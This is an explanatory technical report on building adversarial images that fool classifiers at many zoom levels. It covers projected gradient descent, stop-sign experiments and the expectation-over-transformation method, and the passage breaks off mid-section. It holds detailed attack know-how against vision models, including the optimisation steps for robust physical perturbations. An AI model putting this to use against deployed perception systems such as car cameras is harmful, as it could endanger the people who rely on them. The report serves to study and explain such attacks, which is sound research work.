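# Scale-invariant adversarial examples: optimising one perturbation over many random rescalings of an image

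## What is a scale-invariant adversarial example?

A scale-invariant adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a neural network gives it the same wrong label at every size within a stated range. A person looking at an altered photograph of a cat still sees a cat and notices nothing odd. The phrase comes from Anish Athalye's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017), a short post from OpenAI, where he then worked. Researchers could already make altered images that fooled a network, but most were fragile, and enlarging the picture slightly often restored the correct label. Athalye searched for a single alteration that would work at many sizes.

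### The classifier and its mistakes

An image classifier is a function that takes the red, green and blue values of each pixel in an image and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples* attacks Inception v3, a widely used network trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. In this setup, the network takes a square of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, 268,203 numbers in all, and returns probabilities for 1,000 labels. P(y | x) is the probability of label y given image x. The probabilities add up to one, so raising the probability of "guacamole" lowers that of "tabby cat" or some other label. Inception v3 does well on ordinary photographs, ranking the right label among its five most probable ones 93.9% of the time.

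Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that changes people could hardly see were enough to make a network mislabel every image they tried, on several quite different networks. This contradicted the usual assumption that a tiny change to a correctly labelled image leaves the label alone. Random noise is far less effective. When they added so much noise to handwritten digits that a person could barely read them, the network still got about half of them right. Perturbations optimised against the network reduced its accuracy to zero, even though they were roughly a sixteenth as large.

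In this report, an adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong output, while a person still sees the original content. The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses a similar definition in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It classes such inputs as "evasion attacks", in which the attacker changes the model's input but not the trained model. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) reviews a decade of attacks and defences and still describes deep networks as vulnerable to perturbations that human eyes miss.

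Why should such a small change matter at all? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that is mostly arithmetic. Take a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Now move every input by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative. If there are n inputs and the average weight has size m, the total grows by

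ε · m · n

No pixel changes by more than ε, but the change in the weighted total grows with the number of pixels. With 268,203 inputs and ε = 2/255, the total moves by about 2,100 times the average weight. The direction of the change matters far more than its size, because random increases and decreases of the same size would mostly cancel, typically moving the total by only about four times the average weight (assuming weights of similar size).

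Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are linear enough for the same thing to happen. As evidence, they showed that a perturbation computed as if the network were linear does fool it. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) reproduces the standard illustration from their work, a perturbed image of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" with high confidence. The perturbation had ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store.

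### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker may do

Some attackers accept any wrong label, but Athalye wanted a particular one, called the target class. For a photograph of a cat, the target is "desktop computer" in his post and "guacamole", an arbitrary choice, in the step-by-step guide. Hitting a target is harder than causing any error, since every targeted success also gets the label wrong.

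The attacker also needs a limit, because otherwise they could simply replace the cat with a photograph of guacamole. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, again written ε, which is the most that any pixel value may change. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, and an 8-bit image divides that range into 255 steps, so a budget of 2/255 lets each colour value move up or down by up to two steps. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this kind of limit by arguing that a classifier should not respond to differences too small for a camera or file format to record.

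In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treat the set of allowed perturbations as part of the definition of the attack, so a claim about robustness has no exact meaning until that set is specified. They also concede that a per-pixel limit is only a rough stand-in for what people perceive, and call better measures of visual similarity an important direction for research. The limit is a convention, but it allows researchers to compare two classifiers on equal terms. Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed the target label and looked for the smallest perturbation that would make the classifier assign it.

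Athalye had white-box access, meaning that he had the network's parameters and could compute its gradients. This access is easy to get for Inception v3 because anyone can download the weights. A black-box attacker doesn't have the parameters and can at most submit images and see the network's outputs. NIST defines white-box access more broadly, to include full knowledge of the training data and any defences, and acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption. People still make it because it lets them test a system against the worst case.

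### Projected gradient descent

With a target class y_t, an original image x and a budget ε, the attacker's problem for a single view of the image is to find an altered image x′ that solves the following:

maximise log P(y_t | x′)

subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel value i

The logarithm does not change which image is best. It turns the objective into the negative of the cross-entropy loss, which programmers already use to train classifiers. The same software can therefore adjust the image while keeping the weights fixed, instead of keeping the images fixed and adjusting the weights, as in training.

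The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker starts with x′ = x and then repeats two operations:

1. Compute the gradient of log P(y_t | x′) with respect to the image, which is a list of 268,203 slopes, one for each pixel value, and take a small step along it: x′ ← x′ + α · ∇ log P(y_t | x′), where α sets the length of the step.
2. Clip the result. Any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original goes back to the edge of its allowance, and any value below 0 or above 1 goes back to that limit.

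Suppose a pixel value starts at 0.500 and the budget is 2/255, or about 0.008. If the gradient step moves it to 0.512, clipping brings it back to 0.508. This clipping is the "projection" in projected gradient descent. The method is called "descent" because software usually minimises the loss instead of maximising its negative.

The optimisation loop is fast. In the guacamole demonstration, which used a budget of 2/255, Athalye printed the loss every ten steps. The probability of "guacamole", calculated from those losses, was about 1.5% after ten steps, 56% after twenty, 97% after thirty and a little over 99% after a hundred. The final image looked the same as the original cat.

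PGD is a family of methods, and experimenters do not always make clear which one they used. Athalye's loop steps along the gradient itself, so each pixel changes in proportion to its slope. Mądry and colleagues step along the sign of the gradient, so every pixel with a nonzero slope moves up or down by the same amount α. Goodfellow and colleagues justify using the sign by arguing that, if the network is roughly linear near the current image, the best single step under a per-pixel limit changes every pixel by the full amount allowed. The sign version also usually has a different aim, which is to raise the loss on the correct label and accept whatever wrong label results, though an attacker can direct it at a chosen label instead. Athalye starts from the original image, while Mądry and colleagues start from a random point within the perturbation limit.

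None of these versions is guaranteed to find the best perturbation, because the objective has many local peaks and a gradient method climbs whichever one is nearby. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images, taken from two standard sets of small pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD finds about as good a perturbation as any gradient method will, at least on images of that size, though they add that isolated better solutions could still exist. A failed run is therefore evidence, but not proof, that no adversarial example exists.

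### What "scale-invariant" means here

The single-view problem does not account for image size, so the optimisation loop may use any pattern of pixels that raises the target's probability in that one view, including patterns that resizing destroys.

Write r_s(x′) for the altered image after zooming by a factor s. The image x′ is scale-invariant over the range from a to b if

the most probable label for r_s(x′) is y_t, for every s between a and b

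The same x′ must work at every scale s. If an attacker computes a separate perturbation for each size, they only solve the single-view problem repeatedly. That doesn't help against a camera moving towards a printed picture, because the print cannot change as the camera approaches.

An adversarial example is "scale-invariant" only over a chosen range of sizes. If an attacker optimises an image for zooms between one and three times, for example, the definition doesn't require it to fool the classifier at a zoom of six or at half size. Nobody can test every value of s within the range, so in practice a claim of scale invariance is based on the share of sampled sizes at which the wrong label appeared.

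"Scale-invariant" here describes the attack, not the classifier. In computer vision, the term normally describes a recognition system that gives an object the same label at any size, which is a desirable property. If a classifier returned identical probabilities for an image at all sizes, any ordinary adversarial example against it would be scale-invariant with no extra work by the attacker. Attackers need a special method only because real classifiers respond differently to the same image at different sizes.

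Two other methods have similar names. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, average over copies of an image with pixel values divided by powers of two. By "scale" they mean brightness, and they attribute the invariance to the networks. Image-scaling attacks, described by Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) in *Seeing is Not Believing*, hide a second picture that appears only when software shrinks the image to the network's input size. According to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), these attacks would work even on a network that resisted every adversarial example.

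### Where the idea came from

The idea of a scale-invariant adversarial example arose as a rebuttal to *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, which Jiajun Lu and three colleagues posted on 12 July 2017. They argued that perturbed images lose their effect as the viewing distance changes, and asked whether anyone could build examples that work under many or most viewing conditions.

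Athalye's post came out five days later, on 17 July, and he presented it as a challenge to a claim "from last week". In the section headed "Scale-invariant adversarial examples", he describes optimising an image against a large collection of classifiers that each rescale it at random. He then covers random rotations, shifts and noise. Athalye and Ilya Sutskever, also of OpenAI, followed the post with a short paper on 24 July.

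By December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, three of the four researchers who wrote the 12 July paper, had built such examples themselves. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) reported perturbations that fooled two standard object detectors, which have to locate an object as well as name it. The perturbations carried over from frame to frame in video and also worked on physical objects, but they had to be large.

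The fullest account is *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, published at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. In it, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) describe a general method called expectation over transformation (EOT), which treats rescaling as one of the changes an image might undergo. They also extended the method from flat images to solid objects, including a 3D-printed turtle that Inception v3 labelled "rifle" from most angles.

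## Why did changing the distance seem to protect image classifiers?

Before presenting his own method, Athalye showed an ordinary attack failing. He perturbed a photograph of a cat until Inception v3 labelled it "desktop computer". Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 was enough to make "tabby cat" the top label again.

In an image 299 pixels wide, a zoom of 1.002 about the centre moves the outermost pixels by only about 0.3 of a pixel and the middle ones hardly at all. But software has to blend neighbouring pixels to compute the enlarged image, and this can weaken the perturbation far more than it changes the picture of the cat. With linear interpolation, a pixel near the edge gets roughly 70% of its old value plus 30% of its neighbour's. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, so the cat looks the same. In a perturbation, +ε may be next to −ε, and blending them leaves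 only 0.4ε.

*Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (2018) gives another example of the same fragility. A network labelled an attacked picture of a Labrador "tennis ball" with 76% confidence. Magnifying the picture, or rotating it by one degree in either direction, restored the label "Labrador retriever".

Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, had already measured the effect on 10,000 attacked images of handwritten digits, all of which their network misclassified. When they trimmed each image from 28 by 28 pixels to 27 by 27 and stretched it back, the network classified 78% of them correctly. Shifting each image sideways by one pixel corrected 65%, while adding random noise corrected only 28%. However, the attack was weak because it increased each perturbation only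 until the network first made a mistake.

### Why the object survives a crop and the perturbation does not

The most developed explanation came two years before Athalye's post, in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015). Luo, Boix and colleagues studied what happens when a network is given only part of an image, cropped and rescaled to fill its input. They called this a "foveation", after the fovea, the small area of the retina that gives sharp vision.

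They started from the linear explanation of adversarial examples that Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed, but found that the network's score changed roughly linearly only for small changes around a real photograph. If the network were linear everywhere, a perturbation would change the score by the same amount with or without a photograph underneath, but the score for the perturbation alone was unrelated to the change it caused when added to a photograph.

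Luo and colleagues also found that the part of the perturbation lying on the object lowered accuracy about as much as the whole perturbation, while the part on the background lowered it much less. They concluded that networks are locally linear in the regions containing an object they recognise, and may be non-linear elsewhere.

Write δ for the perturbation, T for the crop and rescaling, and w for the weights of the linear approximation. Cropping and ordinary interpolation are themselves linear operations, so the score after the crop splits in two:

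score of T(x + δ) ≈ w·T(x) + w·T(δ)

The first term is the object's contribution and the second is the perturbation's. A network trained on ImageNet learns from objects at many sizes and positions, so the first term should stay about the same after a crop. Luo and colleagues' second hypothesis is that this stability does not extend to perturbations, which look nothing like the objects in the training set. Suppose the object gives "tabby cat" a lead of 10 points over the next-highest class and the perturbation takes away 11. If a crop leaves the object's contribution unchanged but cuts the perturbation's effect to 4, "tabby cat" is ahead again, by 6 points.

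They tested this on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet with three networks, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the top five. AlexNet, the oldest of the three, was 78.4% accurate with no attack, 0.5% under attack, and 78.0% when the attacked image was cropped to the object. GoogLeNet and VGG fell to about 1% or less under the same attack and recovered to about 83% after the crop, a few points below their normal accuracy.

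Cropping also removes distracting background, which could explain some of the recovery. Without any attack, the crop raised AlexNet's accuracy to 81.9%, so that is the fairer baseline for the 78.0%. The crops followed boxes that people had drawn around the objects, which a working system wouldn't have. When software chose the regions instead, AlexNet still recovered to 70.8%. In a more direct test, Luo and colleagues found that the crop changed the perturbation's term more than the other term.

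They also tested an attacker who expects the crop, by computing perturbations for images already cropped to the object. AlexNet's accuracy fell to 1.8%. Moving the crop slightly to include some background brought accuracy back to 76.8%, and pasting the attacked object back into the full picture brought it to 75.1%. From this they argued that a defender can always use a different crop from the one the attacker prepared for. The defender can do this after the attack has been made, because choosing a new crop at test time is easy, unlike retraining the network.

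The near-complete recovery depends on the kind of attack. Luo and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that would cause an error, so each one was barely strong enough to work, and any loss of strength could make it fail. In the invented example, a perturbation that took away 30 points instead of 11 would still take away almost 11 after the same proportional loss, which is more than the object's 10.

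Their own figures show some of this. With the perturbation fixed at an average change of 5.3 per pixel on the scale from 0 to 255, the crop raised AlexNet's accuracy from 12% to only 54%. That is a large recovery, but many attacks still succeeded, even though the perturbation was well below the level of about 15 at which they judged such changes visible.

The argument about the last move also assumes that the attacker prepares for only one crop. Luo and colleagues did not test a perturbation computed to work across many crops, and their equation does not rule one out.

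### Photographs and the destruction rate

Printing an image and photographing it is a harsher test than cropping a file. To measure how many attacks survive it, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the destruction rate. Take the images that a classifier labels correctly when clean and wrongly when perturbed. For a transformation T, such as printing and photographing,

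destruction rate = (number of these images labelled correctly again after T) / (number of these images)

A rate of 0% means that every attack still causes an error after the transformation, and 100% means that none does. An attack counts as destroyed only if the classifier returns to the correct label. If an attacker wanted "desktop computer" and the classifier labels the transformed image "toaster", the attack has missed its target but has not been destroyed.

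Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with a perturbation budget of 16/255, then printed the images and photographed them with a phone. They compared the fast method, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, with a repeated small-step attack aimed at the label to which the network gave the lowest probability. On the original files the repeated attack was far stronger, leaving 1% of images correctly labelled against 36% for the fast method. On the photographs the fast method was stronger, with accuracy at 36% against 60% for the repeated attack. The destruction rate was 12.5% for the fast method and 72% for the repeated attack.

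They suggested this was because the repeated attack exploits subtler patterns, which depend on exact combinations of pixel values. They also tested only the images on which the attack had worked with high confidence, expecting these to be the most likely to fool the classifier after the view changed. For the repeated attacks, these images were mostly less likely to do so. A strong result on one fixed view was therefore a poor predictor of success after the view changed.

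These photographs involved little real change of distance or angle. Kurakin and colleagues pointed the phone roughly straight at the page, and their software used printed markers to straighten each picture and crop it back to its original size. A car's camera has no such markers to correct for distance and angle, so a stop sign grows and shifts in the image as the car approaches.

### Printed stop signs at two distances

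Lu, Sibai, Fabry and Forsyth tested that situation in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, the paper Athalye was answering. They took 180 photographs of stop signs from a car window, at various distances and angles and in different light. They used 100 of these to attack YOLO, a popular object detector. They also trained a traffic-sign classifier on 150 of the photographs and a German collection of signs, and attacked it on the remaining 30.

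They used three attacks. The first was the fast method with a budget of 0.2, about 25 times the 2/255 used in the guacamole demonstration. The second repeated the fast method's step twenty times with clipping. The third used L-BFGS, the optimiser that Szegedy and colleagues had used, to look for a small perturbation, without clipping. They chose a large budget to show that even strong perturbations would fail, and they mention that smaller ones did even worse in physical tests.

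They cropped the signs, printed the clean and attacked versions on A4 paper and photographed the sheets from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. Because a sheet of A4 is much smaller than a real stop sign, they reasoned that these distances matched a car camera's view from a few metres away. The table gives the share of photographs in which the system recognised a stop sign, followed by the destruction rate.

| System attacked | Attack | Recognised at 0.5 m | Recognised at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
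|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | none | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| Detector | fast | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Detector | iterative | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| Detector | L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |
| Classifier | none | 67% | 30% | – | – |
| Classifier | fast | 47% | 7% | 70% | 22% |
| Classifier | iterative | 40% | 20% | 60% | 67% |
| Classifier | L-BFGS | 67% | 34% | 90% | 100% |

The clearest evidence for the view of Lu's group comes from the iterative attack on the detector. About a third of the successful attacks stopped working at half a metre, and 86% stopped working at a metre and a half. The group attributed this to the fine texture of the perturbations, which a camera can resolve close up but not from further away.

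For the drive-by test, they printed posters of two stop signs, each in one clean and three attacked versions, and fixed them one at a time over a real stop sign. They drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen and ran YOLO on two frames per second. YOLO rarely mislabelled an attacked sign. In one run it labelled the sign a sports ball in two frames and got all the others right. They attributed the two errors to low resolution and the detector's normal error rate.

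They also ran a small lab test of viewing angle. With the camera about 20 cm from a poster, YOLO labelled an attacked sign "toilet" from one angle and "stop sign" from the others. They described this as a simple experiment and left a full study of angle for later.

### The majority-vote argument

A car's camera captures a sign many times as the car approaches, so misclassifying one frame may not matter. Lu's group proposed that the car's software take a rolling majority vote over recent frames. If a perturbation only works within a narrow band of distances, the correct classifications from outside that band should outnumber the wrong ones. They added that attacks are weaker at a distance, so many of the first frames in the vote would be classified correctly.

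Graese and colleagues had put a number on a similar idea the year before. Suppose a camera takes 30 frames in a second and the network gets each attacked frame right 90% of the time. They estimated the chance of 15 wrong frames as

C(30, 15) × 0.1¹⁵

where C(30, 15) is the number of ways to choose 15 frames out of 30. They gave the answer as 1.55 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in a million, although the formula actually comes to 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, about one in six million.

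Either number would be reassuring if the frames were independent, as the calculation assumes. But every frame shows the same printed pattern, and consecutive frames look much the same, so a pattern that fools the network in one frame is more likely to fool it in the next. Lu's group saw this in their own tests, where the detector's ordinary errors were "quite random" while adversarial effects were "quite consistent". Voting across frames cancels random errors better than consistent ones. The argument therefore holds only if the pattern works over a narrow range of distances, which was the point in dispute. Researchers later tested voting against attacks designed for many views.

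The argument also doesn't apply to systems that accept image files directly. Graese and colleagues conceded that an attacker trying to get past an image filter, for example, can submit the exact pixels, with no camera to disturb them.

### How much the stop-sign experiment can support

The results at 1.5 m are hard to interpret because YOLO detected so few clean signs at that distance. Its detection rate for clean signs fell from 65% at 0.5 m to 28% at 1.5 m, while its rate for signs under the iterative attack only fell from 29% to 27%. The attack did less harm at the longer distance mostly because there were fewer correct detections to spoil. A majority vote would not have helped much at 1.5 m even without an attack, since YOLO missed the clean sign in nearly three out of four photographs.

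The destruction rates are based on small groups of signs that differ between distances. The detector's percentages are consistent with groups of 65 and 28, the numbers of clean signs it recognised at each distance. If so, the rise from 32% to 86% is a change from 21 of 65 signs to 24 of 28. The 28 are presumably the easiest signs to recognise, and easy signs may resist a perturbation better at any distance, so part of the rise could come from the change of group. The classifier's percentages at 1.5 m are consistent with a group of only nine signs.

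One of the classifier attacks worked better from further away. Recognition under the fast attack fell from 47% at half a metre to 7% at a metre and a half, and the destruction rate fell from 70% to 22%. The sample is small, and it is unclear which system produced the figures, since the caption of the results table attributes every evaluation to YOLO. Lu's group still took the result seriously. They thought the perturbations made against the classifier were coarser and therefore easier for a camera to pick up from further away, and they wrote that each perturbation works best at some particular distance. But if coarse patterns work from far away and fine ones from close up, distance alone is not much of a defence, and an attacker might try to combine the two.

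They also acknowledged that their attack on the detector was "not an ideal method". YOLO outputs a long list of numbers covering the positions of boxes, the confidence that each box contains something, and the probability of each label. The attack pushed the whole list towards zero, so much of the optimisation went into changing numbers that had nothing to do with stop signs. A more focused attack might have done better. In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that they did not claim detectors were necessarily immune, only that nobody had yet shown a physical example that fooled one. The dispute over detectors outlasted the one over classifiers.

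The more basic limit is that every attack in the July paper was optimised for a single view. The experiment is fair evidence that such attacks often fail when the camera moves, and Athalye and colleagues accept this, citing Luo's and Lu's papers. But the experiment cannot show what happens when the attacker plans for the movement. Kurakin and colleagues had not tried to make their images keep fooling the classifier after being photographed, and they expected attacks that modelled the printing and photographing to succeed more often.

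Despite their paper's title, Lu's group left open whether one adversarial example could work under most viewing conditions. They thought such an example would offer insight into how deep networks represent patterns. If nobody could make one, adversarial examples might be a curiosity of little practical importance. In the terms of Luo's equation, an attacker needs a single δ for which w·T(δ) does enough damage under many different T, and none of these experiments had searched for one.

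## How is one perturbation optimised against many random rescalings?

An attacker who wants one image to work at many sizes can optimise the perturbation to raise the target's average probability over many randomly rescaled copies of the image. This method, from Athalye and colleagues, is called expectation over transformation (EOT), where "expectation" means an average weighted by probability.

The views come from a transformation distribution T, which is the set of changes the image may undergo, with the probability of each. For rescaling, T might be every zoom between one and three times, all equally likely. A draw t from T is then one particular zoom, and t(x′) is the altered image after that zoom. The attacker's problem is to

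maximise E over t ~ T of [ log P(target | t(x′)) ]

subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel value i

where E means the average over T. The constraints are the same as in the single-view problem.

The objective averages the logarithm of the target's probability rather than the probability itself, so a bad failure at one zoom lowers the score a lot, even if the attack does very well everywhere else. Suppose one image gives the target a probability of 99% at one zoom and 1% at another, while a second image gives it 50% at both. The average probability is 50% for both images, but the average logarithm is about −2.3 for the first and −0.7 for the second, so the second scores higher.

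A low average loss also limits how many zooms can fail. The loss at zoom t, −log P(target | t(x′)), is never negative, and it exceeds 0.69 whenever the target's probability is below one half. If the average loss is 0.07, the target's probability can therefore fall below one half on at most about a tenth of the draws from T, and on the rest the target is the most probable label. This guarantee is weaker than scale invariance, which requires success at every scale in the range, because failures in a narrow band of scales barely change the average.

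### Why a few random zooms are enough for each step

Projected gradient descent needs the gradient of this average with respect to the pixels. Nobody can run the network at every zoom between one and three, but the attacker doesn't have to. Suppose first that T contains only three zooms, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and write L₁, L₂ and L₃ for the log-probability of the target at each. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so

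∇(p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃) = p₁∇L₁ + p₂∇L₂ + p₃∇L₃

The left side is the gradient of the average, and the right side is the average of the gradients.

For a continuous range of zooms, an integral replaces the sum, and swapping the derivative and the integral needs some justification. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, list conditions for a harder problem, in which the variables being optimised also change the distribution. The functions must be smooth, and the gradient must stay within a bound that has a finite integral. They say that such conditions usually hold in machine learning. The attacker's problem is easier because changing a pixel does not change which zooms are likely.

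The attacker can now estimate the right side by sampling. They draw n zooms t₁, …, tₙ independently from T and compute

g = (1/n) · [ ∇ log P(target | t₁(x′)) + … + ∇ log P(target | tₙ(x′)) ]

Each term has the true gradient as its expected value, so their average does too, which makes it an unbiased estimate. A single g may be far from the true gradient, but the errors average out to zero over many repeated draws. Mohamed and colleagues prefer unbiased estimates because they make it possible to guarantee that the optimisation converges.

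Neural network training uses the same kind of estimate. *An Introduction to Discrete Variational Autoencoders* (2025) sets it out and identifies it with stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small random batch of examples in place of the whole population. In EOT, the batch consists of random rescalings of the image.

The attacker should draw new zooms at every step. Keeping the same ten throughout would optimise the image for those ten, and it could then fail at zooms in between. *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (2021), which addresses a related problem, keeps one random sample through all the steps of a short attack. This reduces noise and computation but overfits the result to that sample. The paper describes the expected overfitting as weak because its attacks usually take no more than ten steps. An attack of several hundred steps has far more opportunity to overfit.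 Athalye and colleagues draw new transformations at each step, though for solid objects, where computing a new view takes a lot of computation, they reuse up to 80% of a batch of 40 and require at least eight new views.

### The same attack, seen as an attack on many classifiers

The "large ensemble of stochastic classifiers" in Athalye's OpenAI post is the same calculation under another name. Zooming by a factor s and then running Inception v3 is itself a function from images to probabilities, so each s defines a classifier

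f_s(x) = f(r_s(x))

All these classifiers share the same weights and differ only in the zoom they first apply to the image. Choosing one at random for each run gives a stochastic ensemble, and the average log-probability over its members is exactly the EOT objective. The attacker can therefore put a random zoom in front of the network and run ordinary PGD on the combination.

This view makes the attack easy to program. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a software library with a wrapper that averages a classifier's predictions and gradients over a chosen number of random transformations. An attack can use the averaged gradients. The identity also holds when a defender adds the randomness, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) applies it to that case.

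EOT averages the losses from each view, but an attack can instead average the network's outputs over the views and compute one loss from the result. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) compared these approaches in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, attacking classifiers that themselves average predictions over several random transformations. Against these classifiers, averaging the losses gave the noisiest gradients and the weakest attack of the four versions they tried. Averaging the network's raw scores, before it converts them into probabilities, worked better.

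Their finding does not apply directly to a scale-invariant image, which has to fool a classifier that receives one zoom at a time. If the attacker averages raw scores, a very high score at one zoom can make up for a failure at another. Averaging the logarithms of the scores instead largely prevents this.

### One iteration, step by step

Each iteration goes as follows:

1. Draw n zoom factors from T.
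2. Resample the current image x′ at each factor, which gives n resized images.
3. Run the network on each one and compute the log-probability of the target.
4. Pass the gradient back through the network to the resized image, and from there back through the resampling to x′.
5. Average the n gradients.
6. Take a small step along the average.
7. Clip every pixel value back to within ε of the original and to between 0 and 1.

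Only the sampling, the resampling and the averaging are new. In step 7 the attacker can also set a budget of zero for some pixels, as Athalye in effect did when he confined the changes to the cat.

Because resampling is linear, step 2 amounts to multiplying the image by a matrix that depends on the zoom but not on the pixel values:

r_s(x′) = A_s · x′

For one colour channel of a 299 by 299 image, the matrix A_s has 89,401 rows and 89,401 columns, or about eight billion entries. With bilinear interpolation, a common method, each new pixel is a weighted average of up to four old ones, so each row has at most four nonzero entries. Software therefore never builds the full matrix. *Spatial Transformer Networks* (2015) describes a differentiable resampling component for neural networks that computes each output pixel from the few source pixels that affect it.

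If g_s is the gradient with respect to the resized image, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to x′ as

A_sᵀ · g_s

where A_sᵀ is A_s with its rows and columns swapped. In practice, each source pixel receives the slope of the output pixel multiplied by its own interpolation weight, a rule that *Universal Correspondence Network* (2016) writes out for bilinear sampling. Suppose an output pixel is 70% of source pixel a and 30% of source pixel b, and raising the output pixel raises the objective at a rate of 2. Then a receives 1.4 and b receives 0.6. A source pixel that contributes to several output pixels adds up what it receives from each. If a zoom pushes a pixel out of the frame, that pixel receives nothing.

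The attacker only needs to know how each original pixel affected the result, which the transpose provides. The transpose always exists, even when the rescaling has no inverse. For example, enlarging an image about its centre can't be inverted because it discards the margins.

The same method handles changes other than rescaling. Athalye and colleagues write their two-dimensional transformations as t(x) = Ax + b, where the matrix A covers rescaling, rotation and shifts, and b covers lightening, darkening and random noise. Since b does not depend on the image, it drops out of the derivative, and the backward pass through t uses only Aᵀ.

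The choice of interpolation can be part of T. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) attacks classifiers that typically take images of 224 by 224 pixels, using a generator whose output is, for example, 256 by 256. It averages the loss over random resizings, random interpolation methods and slightly shifted crops, so that the perturbation does not overfit to one way of resizing. This is sensible because the blending in a zoom of 1.002 was enough to undo Athalye's ordinary attack.

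Bilinear interpolation also performs poorly under severe changes of scale and passes gradients back badly, according to *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* (2019). That paper is mainly about finding the right transformation for an image, whereas the EOT attacker draws the transformation at random and needs gradients only for the pixels. But the attacker still loses some of those gradients when software shrinks an image to much less than half its size without smoothing it first. Each output pixel blends only four original pixels, so some original pixels are skipped and get no gradient from that view.

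### A four-pixel illustration

The following example is invented and small enough to check by hand. The image has four pixels in a row, x = (0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5). The "classifier" is a linear model with weights w = (3, −1, 1, −3), and a positive score means that the attacker has fooled it. The clean image scores

1.2 − 0.4 + 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.2

A twofold zoom keeps the two middle pixels and repeats each one, so it maps (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) to (x₂, x₂, x₃, x₃). The clean image looks the same after this zoom, so it still scores −0.2. Suppose the image is equally likely to appear at normal size or zoomed.

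At normal size, the gradient of the score is w. For the zoomed view, the attacker multiplies w by Aᵀ. The second pixel fills the first two places, so its gradient is 3 − 1 = 2. The third fills the last two, so its gradient is 1 − 3 = −2. The outer pixels are outside the frame, so their gradients are 0. The gradient for the zoomed view is therefore (0, 2, −2, 0), which has the opposite sign from w at both middle pixels. The attacker then moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign.

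| Attack | Gradient used | Perturbation | Change in score at normal size | Change in score at 2× zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scale | (3, −1, 1, −3) | (+ε, −ε, +ε, −ε) | +8ε | −4ε |
| Both scales | (1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5) | (+ε, +ε, −ε, −ε) | +4ε | +4ε |

The one-scale attack succeeds at normal size when 8ε exceeds 0.2, or ε exceeds 0.025. At the zoomed size, it moves the score away from success, and a larger ε moves it further. With ε = 0.03, the score is +0.04 at normal size and −0.32 at the zoomed size.

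The averaged attack succeeds at both sizes when ε is above 0.05, which is double the ε needed for the first size alone. With ε = 0.06, both scores are +0.04. No perturbation can succeed at both sizes with ε at or below 0.05, because the zoomed score depends only on the two middle pixels and cannot rise by more than 4ε.

The shape of the perturbation also changes. The one-scale pattern alternates from pixel to pixel, so the zoom breaks it up, while the averaged pattern stays intact because it has one raised half and one lowered half. In a linear model, EOT only adds up the directions that help at each scale, and those that help at one scale but hurt at another tend to cancel. A real network is not linear over large changes, so the attacker has to recompute the gradients at every step.

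### How many samples to draw

The random error in the averaged gradient falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of sampled rescalings, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. The compute required rises in proportion to n, because each sampled rescaling needs its own forward and backward pass through the network.

The noise can be large. In the illustration, the second pixel's slope is −1 at normal size and 2 at the zoom, with a true average of 0.5. If the attacker estimates that average from n randomly sampled sizes, the typical error is 1.5/√n. That is about 0.47 with ten samples, nearly as large as the true average, and 0.24 with forty.

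Some of this noise cancels over successive steps. Sitawarin and colleagues cite a standard result for smooth, convex problems (those with a single peak or valley), in which the error after K steps shrinks in proportion to

1/K + σ/√K

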